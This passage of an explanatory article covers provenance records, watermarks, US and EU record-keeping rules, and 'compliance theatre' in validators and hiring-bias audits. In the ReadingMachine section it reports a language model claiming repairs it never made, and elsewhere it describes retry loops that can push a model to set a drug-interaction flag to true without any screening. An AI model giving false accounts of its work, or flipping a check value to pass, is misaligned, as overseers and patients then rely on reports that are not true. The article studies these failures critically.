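The signature on the raw output no longer matches once a rule inserts a warning or software even changes the spacing in a JSON object. The old signature remains valid for the original file, so the company should keep that file and sign the repaired one separately, though neither signature is evidence that the dose is right.

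C2PA, a technical standard for recording where digital content came from, can connect the two versions. Its records, called manifests, contain signed statements about a piece of content and a hash that ties them to it. For the repaired answer, the steps would be:

1. The software signs a manifest for the raw output, with a statement that an AI model created it.
2. The repair rule inserts the warning, so the text no longer matches the hash in that manifest.
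3. The software creates a new manifest with the hash of the repaired text. It lists the edit as an action and includes the earlier version, with its manifest, as an "ingredient".
4. The software signs the new manifest.

A reader can then see that AI created the text and that a later step edited it. If the software skips the last two steps, a checking program can report only that the text doesn't match its manifest, not whether someone added a warning or changed the dose.

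C2PA doesn't replace the log, because a manifest can record that an edit took place without including the original words. It also works less well for plain text than for images and documents, which have room for metadata. A sentence copied into an email will usually lose its manifest.

### What an edit does to a watermark

A statistical watermark is in the choice of words, so it can survive copying. In one common design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into two halves at each step, "green" and "red", and makes green tokens slightly more likely. Ordinary text has about 50% green tokens and watermarked text has more. If g of T tokens are green, a detector with the key calculates

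z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

and reports a watermark if z is above a threshold such as 4, which ordinary text would exceed by chance about three times in 100,000.

The edits below are invented and apply to a hypothetical answer with 100 tokens, 75 of them green. Half of the added warning's tokens are green, as is usual.

| Edit | Green tokens | z | Signature on the raw output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 of 100 | 5.0 | Matches |
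| Change "mg" to "mcg", at a cost of two green tokens | 73 of 100 | 4.6 | Doesn't match |
| Add a 20-token warning | 85 of 120 | 4.6 | Doesn't match |
| Keep only 40 tokens | 30 of 40 | 3.2 | Doesn't match |

The watermark survives an edit that makes the dose a thousand times too small, so it isn't evidence that the text is unaltered. It also doesn't show which words the company added. It can detect that a model probably wrote much of a text, but only if the text is long enough. The paracetamol answer is so short that it could score below the threshold even unedited. Constrained decoding weakens the signal further, because a step with only one permitted token leaves no choice for the watermark to influence.

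### What US rules require

The FDA has had rules on preserving earlier versions of electronic records since 1997, in Part 11 of Title 21 of the federal regulations. According to eCFR's *§ 11.1 Scope*, Part 11 covers electronic records that FDA regulations require and those that companies submit to the agency under the main drug and public health laws. It exempts several kinds of food records.

eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* requires secure, computer-generated audit trails for systems whose access the record-keeper controls. The trails must show when operators made entries or took actions that created, changed or deleted a record, and "record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information". The company must keep the trail at least as long as the record itself and make it available to the FDA.

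Buta writes on the blog of ISPE, a pharmaceutical engineering society, that many teams think it is enough to log who changed what and when. A log entry such as "09:14, insert-unit v2 changed dose_unit" would meet that standard but omit the old value.

FDA enforces Part 11 less strictly than the regulation is written. In *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003), guidance still on its website, the agency said it would interpret Part 11 narrowly and did not intend to enforce the audit-trail provision while it reviewed the rules. It continues to enforce the other regulations that require the records, including any that forbid obscuring earlier entries. Where no such regulation applies, it advises companies to decide on audit trails according to the risk to product quality, safety and record integrity.

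Part 11 probably does not cover a public health assistant unless an FDA regulation requires its developer to keep the answers. A drug maker that uses a language model to write manufacturing records is in a different position. The law firm Dechert describes an FDA letter to a manufacturer that had used an AI tool to generate drug specifications, manufacturing procedures and control records. When investigators found gaps, the manufacturer's representatives reportedly blamed the tool for not flagging the requirements.

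Part 11 might not protect a raw output that the software repairs before saving anything, because there is no earlier entry for the repair to obscure. Its wording about operators also fits automatic repairs poorly. A company in a regulated field can avoid both problems by saving the raw output first and adding the repaired text as a later version.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for logging and for marking content. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system once it is in use.

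These duties haven't started yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, which include many medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The duties apply to the health assistant only if it is high-risk.

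Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention raw outputs or repair rules. The Act gives no specific guidance on what data to log, as the appliedAI Institute notes, so developers have to work this out from the system's purpose and risks. For an assistant that gives drug doses, a log that left out repairs would be hard to defend, since no one could tell from it that a repair rule had inserted the wrong unit.

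The marking rule, Article 50(2), has a much wider scope. Since 2 August 2026, it has required companies that provide systems for generating text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can read, and to give people a way to detect it. Systems that were on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

Under the European Commission's guidelines (2026), content that mixes AI-generated and human material needs a mark, so the prose the user reads in the paracetamol answer still needs one after a company adds its own warning. The rule doesn't cover very short outputs, source code, or data that only machines process, so a unit field that only another program reads doesn't need a mark. A rejected attempt that nobody sees shouldn't need one either.

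The assistant's provider may rely on a mark added by the model's provider, but is still responsible for showing that it complies. If a repair breaks that mark, the assistant's provider may have to replace it. The simplest order is to repair the output, check it again, and then sign the final text.

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is more specific about methods. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, the code calls for both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, with optional fingerprinting or logging. IPTC adds that C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's description of signed metadata, although the code doesn't name it.

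The marking rule doesn't require the kind of record in the paracetamol example. The European Commission states that providers don't have to keep a full chain of a text's origin and modifications. A lawful mark can therefore identify the whole message as AI-generated, including the one sentence the company wrote.

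## When a passed check says little: compliance theatre

A good provenance record shows that an output passed a check and what repairs it needed first, but not whether the output serves the check's purpose. Compliance theatre means meeting the visible form of a requirement without serving its purpose. Suppose a hospital puts an "allergies checked" box on each form so that nobody gives penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it. If a nurse ticks the box on a whole stack of forms at the start of a shift, the forms all comply, but patients are no safer because nobody has checked their allergies.

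An honest error is different from compliance theatre. A nurse who asks about allergies but mishears the answer has still done the check that the box records. A narrow check can also be useful. A JSON parser detects only broken syntax, which is fine as long as nobody treats valid JSON as evidence that the dose it contains is correct.

One way to recognise compliance theatre is to ask whether the check would still have passed if the thing it stands for had been missing. If a nurse ticks the boxes in advance instead of after asking each patient, they are ticked even for patients the nurse had no time to ask, so the ticks don't show who was asked. This can happen unintentionally, as when software ticks boxes in advance and its developer doesn't notice.

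### How repair separates the sign from the property

Most checks measure something that only indicates what the developer wants. The health assistant's schema might require at least one source, because an answer that lists a source is more likely to rest on one. This is true as long as the model lists the leaflet mainly when the leaflet is in its prompt. Once the software rejects empty lists and asks again, the model can pass by adding "Patient leaflet for paracetamol" to an answer it wrote without any leaflet.

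*Null Compliance* (2024), a study of a New York City law on hiring software, points to a long-standing observation in social science that measurements become less reliable the more people use them to make decisions. A retry loop is an extreme case because it uses the measurement to decide what happens to every output, and it retries until an output passes or the attempts run out.

### A safety flag that has to be true

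The clinical schema in Shen's study, where retries raised compliance from 89.0% to 99.0%, requires flags for allergy checking and drug-interaction screening as well as codes, doses and units. The only permitted value for each flag is true. If the model writes false, the validator reports a value outside the permitted list, the same error it reports for "BD" in place of "BID". The program then returns the error to the model with an instruction to correct it while preserving clinical accuracy.

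For "BD" the correction leaves the meaning unchanged, but for a flag it reverses the statement. With an invented field name, it would look like this:

```text
First attempt:   "interactions_screened": false
Error:           "interactions_screened" must be true
Second attempt:  "interactions_screened": true
```

During the second call, the model may have compared the proposed drug with the patient's other medicines, which would be something like screening, or it may just have changed the word. The output is the same either way. Shen describes no tool for looking up interactions, and the model had only a short written scenario, so it couldn't have checked a medicine that the scenario left out. The corrected flag is evidence that the model responded to an error message, but little evidence that it screened for interactions.

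A flag that was true from the start is hardly better evidence, because the original prompt stated the schema's constraints and included two example outputs in the correct format, presumably with both flags set to true.

Shen doesn't report how often a retry changed a flag. Shen counts each failed output once, by its first error, and doesn't break the errors down by field. Values outside a permitted list account for 54 of the 106 failures. Some of those could involve flags, although the paper's examples involve abbreviations and capital letters. The models may never have written `false`. In that case no retry reversed a flag, but the flags had the same value in every output and so gave the reader no information.

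This is a criticism of the schema more than of Shen's results, which concern only structural compliance.

The retry can also destroy information. Suppose a model accurately records which of 1,000 prescriptions it compared with the patient's other medicines, writing true for the 900 it compared and false for the 100 it didn't. The 100 false values are the most useful in the batch, because a pharmacist can go straight to those prescriptions. After successful retries, all 1,000 values are true, so the pharmacist has to check all the prescriptions or none of them.

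No unscreened prescription should reach a patient, so the validator should stop any output whose flag is false. But returning that output to the same model as a formatting error is a mistake, because it should trigger the screening instead.

A program that does the screening can set the value itself. It would take the proposed medicine and the patient's current ones, look up each pair in a database of interactions, and write a record like this:

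```json
{
  "interaction_screen": {
    "status": "completed",
    "medicines_checked": ["ibuprofen", "warfarin"],
    "database": "interactions-2026-11",
    "result": "serious interaction found"
  }
}
```

The model isn't allowed to write this field. If the database is offline, the program writes "not done" and the prescription waits. The record also stores whether screening happened separately from its result, which a single flag can't do. In this example, a "screened" flag would correctly be true even though the patient shouldn't get the ibuprofen.

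| How the flag became true | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|
| The prompt required true and the model wrote it | The model followed the prompt |
| The model wrote false, then true after an error message | The model responded to the message |
| Constrained decoding permitted only true | The decoding software works |
| A program set it after running the lookup | The screening ran on the medicines listed |

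The screening in the last row has limits too, since it will miss a daily aspirin that the patient forgot to mention. But that is an honest error, and a reviewer can see that aspirin wasn't on the list of medicines.

### Reported repairs that never happened

A model could have produced Shen's flags without the substance they are meant to indicate, but we don't know whether one did. *ReadingMachine* (Morrissey, 2026) describes a system in which this did happen. The system uses language models to map what a large collection of documents contains. It extracts thousands of short claims, sorts them into themes and writes a summary of each theme. Then it looks for claims that the summary left out and has the model rewrite the summary to include them.

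Some themes held so many claims that the rewritten summary exceeded the model's output limit and was cut off, leaving invalid JSON. Morrissey took this to mean the theme was too broad and asked the model to split it. The model repeatedly returned the same themes, even when given explicit instructions to change them and a full history of the failed attempts. Morrissey then required it to explain what repairs it had made. Sometimes it reported repairing the failing themes but had left them unchanged, which Morrissey calls "performative repair".

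The accountability step made things worse in one respect, because it produced a second sign that could be wrong. Anyone who read only the explanations would have thought the themes had changed. A program could have caught the error by comparing the themes before and after.

Morrissey next had one call plan the repair and another carry it out, but the planner still too often failed to split a theme that made sense as a unit. In the version Morrissey kept, one prompt is used only to break up failing themes and doesn't mention elegance. A second prompt may then recombine the pieces, provided that no theme becomes overloaded again. Finally, the software puts the missing claims back in and checks whether the summary still holds, so the repair has to pass the test that the original failed.

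In a run on 152 documents about industrial policy, the number of failing themes fell from four to two, stayed at two, then fell to one and finally to zero. The total number of themes stayed at 34, so counting themes alone would have shown no progress. This was a single run without a comparison, and Morrissey presents it as a demonstration, so it's weak evidence that the two prompts caused the improvement. The false reports are more instructive, because a single case is enough to show that a model's account of its own repair can't replace a check of the result.

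### How organisations meet the letter of a rule

Researchers have studied the same problem in companies and hospitals for decades. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* summarises a 1992 article by the sociologist Lauren Edelman on the US Civil Rights Act. The act prohibited discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin but didn't clearly define discrimination, so organisations had to decide for themselves what compliance meant and how to measure it. Edelman argued that they often responded with visible structures, such as an equal opportunity office or a written policy, which can signal compliance whether or not hiring changes. Such an office may also be effective, so its existence alone doesn't show whether the organisation has reduced discrimination.

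Something similar happens when a developer turns "prescribe safely" into two true-or-false fields. The purpose is broad but the fields are easy to check, and after a while people take compliance to mean passing the check on those fields.

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) reviewed laws that require one party to give another standard information, such as loan terms or surgical risks. They conclude that such laws regularly fail, partly because companies and professionals can follow the wording of a law while ignoring its purpose. One unit of the University of Michigan hospital used the same consent statement for all its procedures and gave it to patients just before the procedure. A validator that checked for a signed consent form would have passed every patient.

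People can also follow a rule in good faith and still misinform. EU guidelines use the word "common" for side effects that occur in 1% to 10% of people who take a medicine. In research that Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite, patients took it to mean about 45% on average, and doctors about 25%. A leaflet with the approved word would pass any check of its wording. The regulator was trying to make the risk clear, so this isn't theatre, but only a test on readers could have revealed the problem.

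Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, goes further and says disclosure "cannot be fixed", which seems too strong. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* objects that the argument overreaches and ignores many cases where disclosure seems to work. Bubb (2015), in *TMI?*, accepts much of the criticism but recommends testing which disclosures work, and cites some that did. When Starbucks had to post calorie counts, the average purchase had 6% fewer calories. One study estimated that Canada's graphic cigarette labels reduced the share of people who smoke by 12.1–19.6%.

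In the calorie study, customers didn't know the calorie counts significantly better than before, but more of them mentioned calories, health or nutrition as a reason for their choice. A test of knowledge alone would have missed this effect. The mixed results for AI disclaimers also support testing each kind of message.

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is a direct test of a required check on software. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose candidates must have an independent auditor check the tools for racial and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates.

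The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer using a tool with a ratio of 0.3 complies if it publishes the figure and meets the law's other requirements.

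For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched for these documents in late 2023 as if applying for jobs. They and the researchers found audit reports from 18 of 391 employers and notices from 13. These counts can't show how many employers broke the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. A missing report is also weak evidence, because the employer may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may be ignoring the law.

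Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could shift the results. If *a* of the *n* known applicants in a group advance, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between *a*/(*n* + *x*) and (*a* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

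Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. Without those 50, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9, comfortably above 0.8. If all 50 were women, the ratio would be 0.6 if none of them advanced and 1.27 if all of them did. Across the audits that disclosed enough to calculate this, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. That assumes all the missing applicants belong to one group, which is unlikely. If they had the same mix as the known applicants, the figure would be 28%.

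Some audits used invented data, which the law allows when there is too little real data. At least one gave made-up applicants scores from a random number generator. That audit was entirely compliance theatre, whatever the auditor intended, because the tool's bias could not affect the result. With enough applicants, random scores make every group's results about equal, even if the tool itself rejects every woman.

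The law as a whole isn't compliance theatre. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8, and without the law the public would probably never have seen those figures. Selective publication may still make the overall results look better than they are. In a companion study to *Null Compliance*, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

Enforcement had the same weakness as the audits. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city agency responsible reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The state comptroller's office reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. The agency hadn't used its own workbook for such reviews. A city review was therefore weak evidence that an audit had no problems.

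### The case for automatic repair

The workbook that nobody used is a good argument for automation, because people skip steps when they are busy, and they improvise. EU law requires each medicine package to include a leaflet covering all the side effects, but in one study that Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite, 40% of leaflets did not indicate how likely any side effect was. Two surveys of the warning that American police must give suspects before questioning found 945 versions, from 21 to 408 words long.

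A fixed rule inserts the same approved text every time. A lawyer or pharmacist can read the text beforehand, and a developer can test the rule on thousands of old outputs before any user sees the result. If the rule is wrong, the error is the same everywhere, so one correction fixes all later outputs, and the developer can find the earlier ones in the log.

ReadingMachine offers a small piece of evidence for this. About a third of the citations had dropped out of its report. When Morrissey gave the model a list of the missing ones and asked it to rewrite the text to include them, it inserted only about a third of them. Morrissey then had the model write a patch, and a Python program made the change. The patch quoted an existing sentence and gave either its replacement or a new sentence to follow it. The final report cited 137 sources. Morrissey thinks the remaining losses occurred when the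 model misquoted a sentence and the program couldn't find it. Unlike a citation the model skips in a rewrite, a failed match is an error that a program can log.

But the program guaranteed only that the text changed. Some claims ended up with as many as 14 citations, and Morrissey did not formally test whether each source supported the claim beside it.

A fixed rule's reliability is therefore an advantage or a danger, depending on the text it inserts. "Ask a pharmacist or doctor before you take a medicine" is suitable advice on every answer about a dose. "Interaction screening completed" reports an event, so a rule that always inserts it will add a false statement whenever no screening took place. The same goes for "A pharmacist reviewed this answer" and for citing a source the model didn't use. Software should write such statements only when it has a record of the event.

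### Measures that could tell substance from show

The pass rate after repair is the easiest figure to collect but one of the least informative, because a loop that runs until outputs pass pushes the rate towards 100% whatever the outputs contain. The pass rate before repair is more informative. For each field, the developer should log the first value, the final value and every error, not just the first error in each output. In Shen's study, such a log would have shown how many safety flags changed from false to true. A starting figure, which DeepSeek's Italian commitments lacked, also allows later claims of improvement to be tested.

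Repaired outputs need their own accuracy figure. Suppose that 890 of 1,000 outputs pass at once and 98% of those are right, while another 100 pass after repair and only 60% of those are right (the accuracies are invented). Repair raises the pass rate from 89% to 99%, but accuracy among passing outputs falls from 98% to about 94%. Repaired outputs account for 40 of the 58 wrong ones that pass. A random sample of 100 final outputs would include only about ten repaired ones, too few to reveal the pattern, so the developer should sample repaired outputs separately. The reviewer shouldn't know which outputs were repaired.

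The sample may have to be large. If a rule makes errors at rate p, the probability of finding none in n outputs is (1 − p)^n. Setting that to 5% gives p of roughly 3/n, so 100 outputs without an error rule out rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out more than one error per 200 outputs, the limit in the earlier cost example, would take about 600 outputs without an error. A program can do the comparison for code fences in seconds, but a pharmacist has to do it for doses, which is another reason to avoid repairs that change doses.

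Planting a failure takes less work and tests for theatre directly. The developer can disconnect the interactions database, submit a prescription for ibuprofen for a patient who takes warfarin, and check the flag. If it still comes out true, it never depended on the screening. The New York comptroller's staff did something similar when they called the city's hotline with test questions about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible agency.

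Warnings and other text that people read must be judged by what people do after reading them. The leaflet test for warning fatigue can also compare different wordings, and a study with invented patients can safely count how many people follow a wrong dose. Asking whether people noticed or understood the warning isn't enough, as the calorie labels show. Text for professionals needs the same test. If pharmacists treat prescriptions marked "not done" and "completed" the same way, the status field isn't protecting anyone, even if the software works perfectly.

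When somebody's bonus depends on one of these figures, they may improve the figure without improving what it is meant to measure. An app can raise the number of leaflet views by opening the leaflet automatically, and a team that knows the planted cases can write a rule for each one. The people who tune the repair rules therefore shouldn't choose the planted cases or review the samples, and the cases should change regularly.
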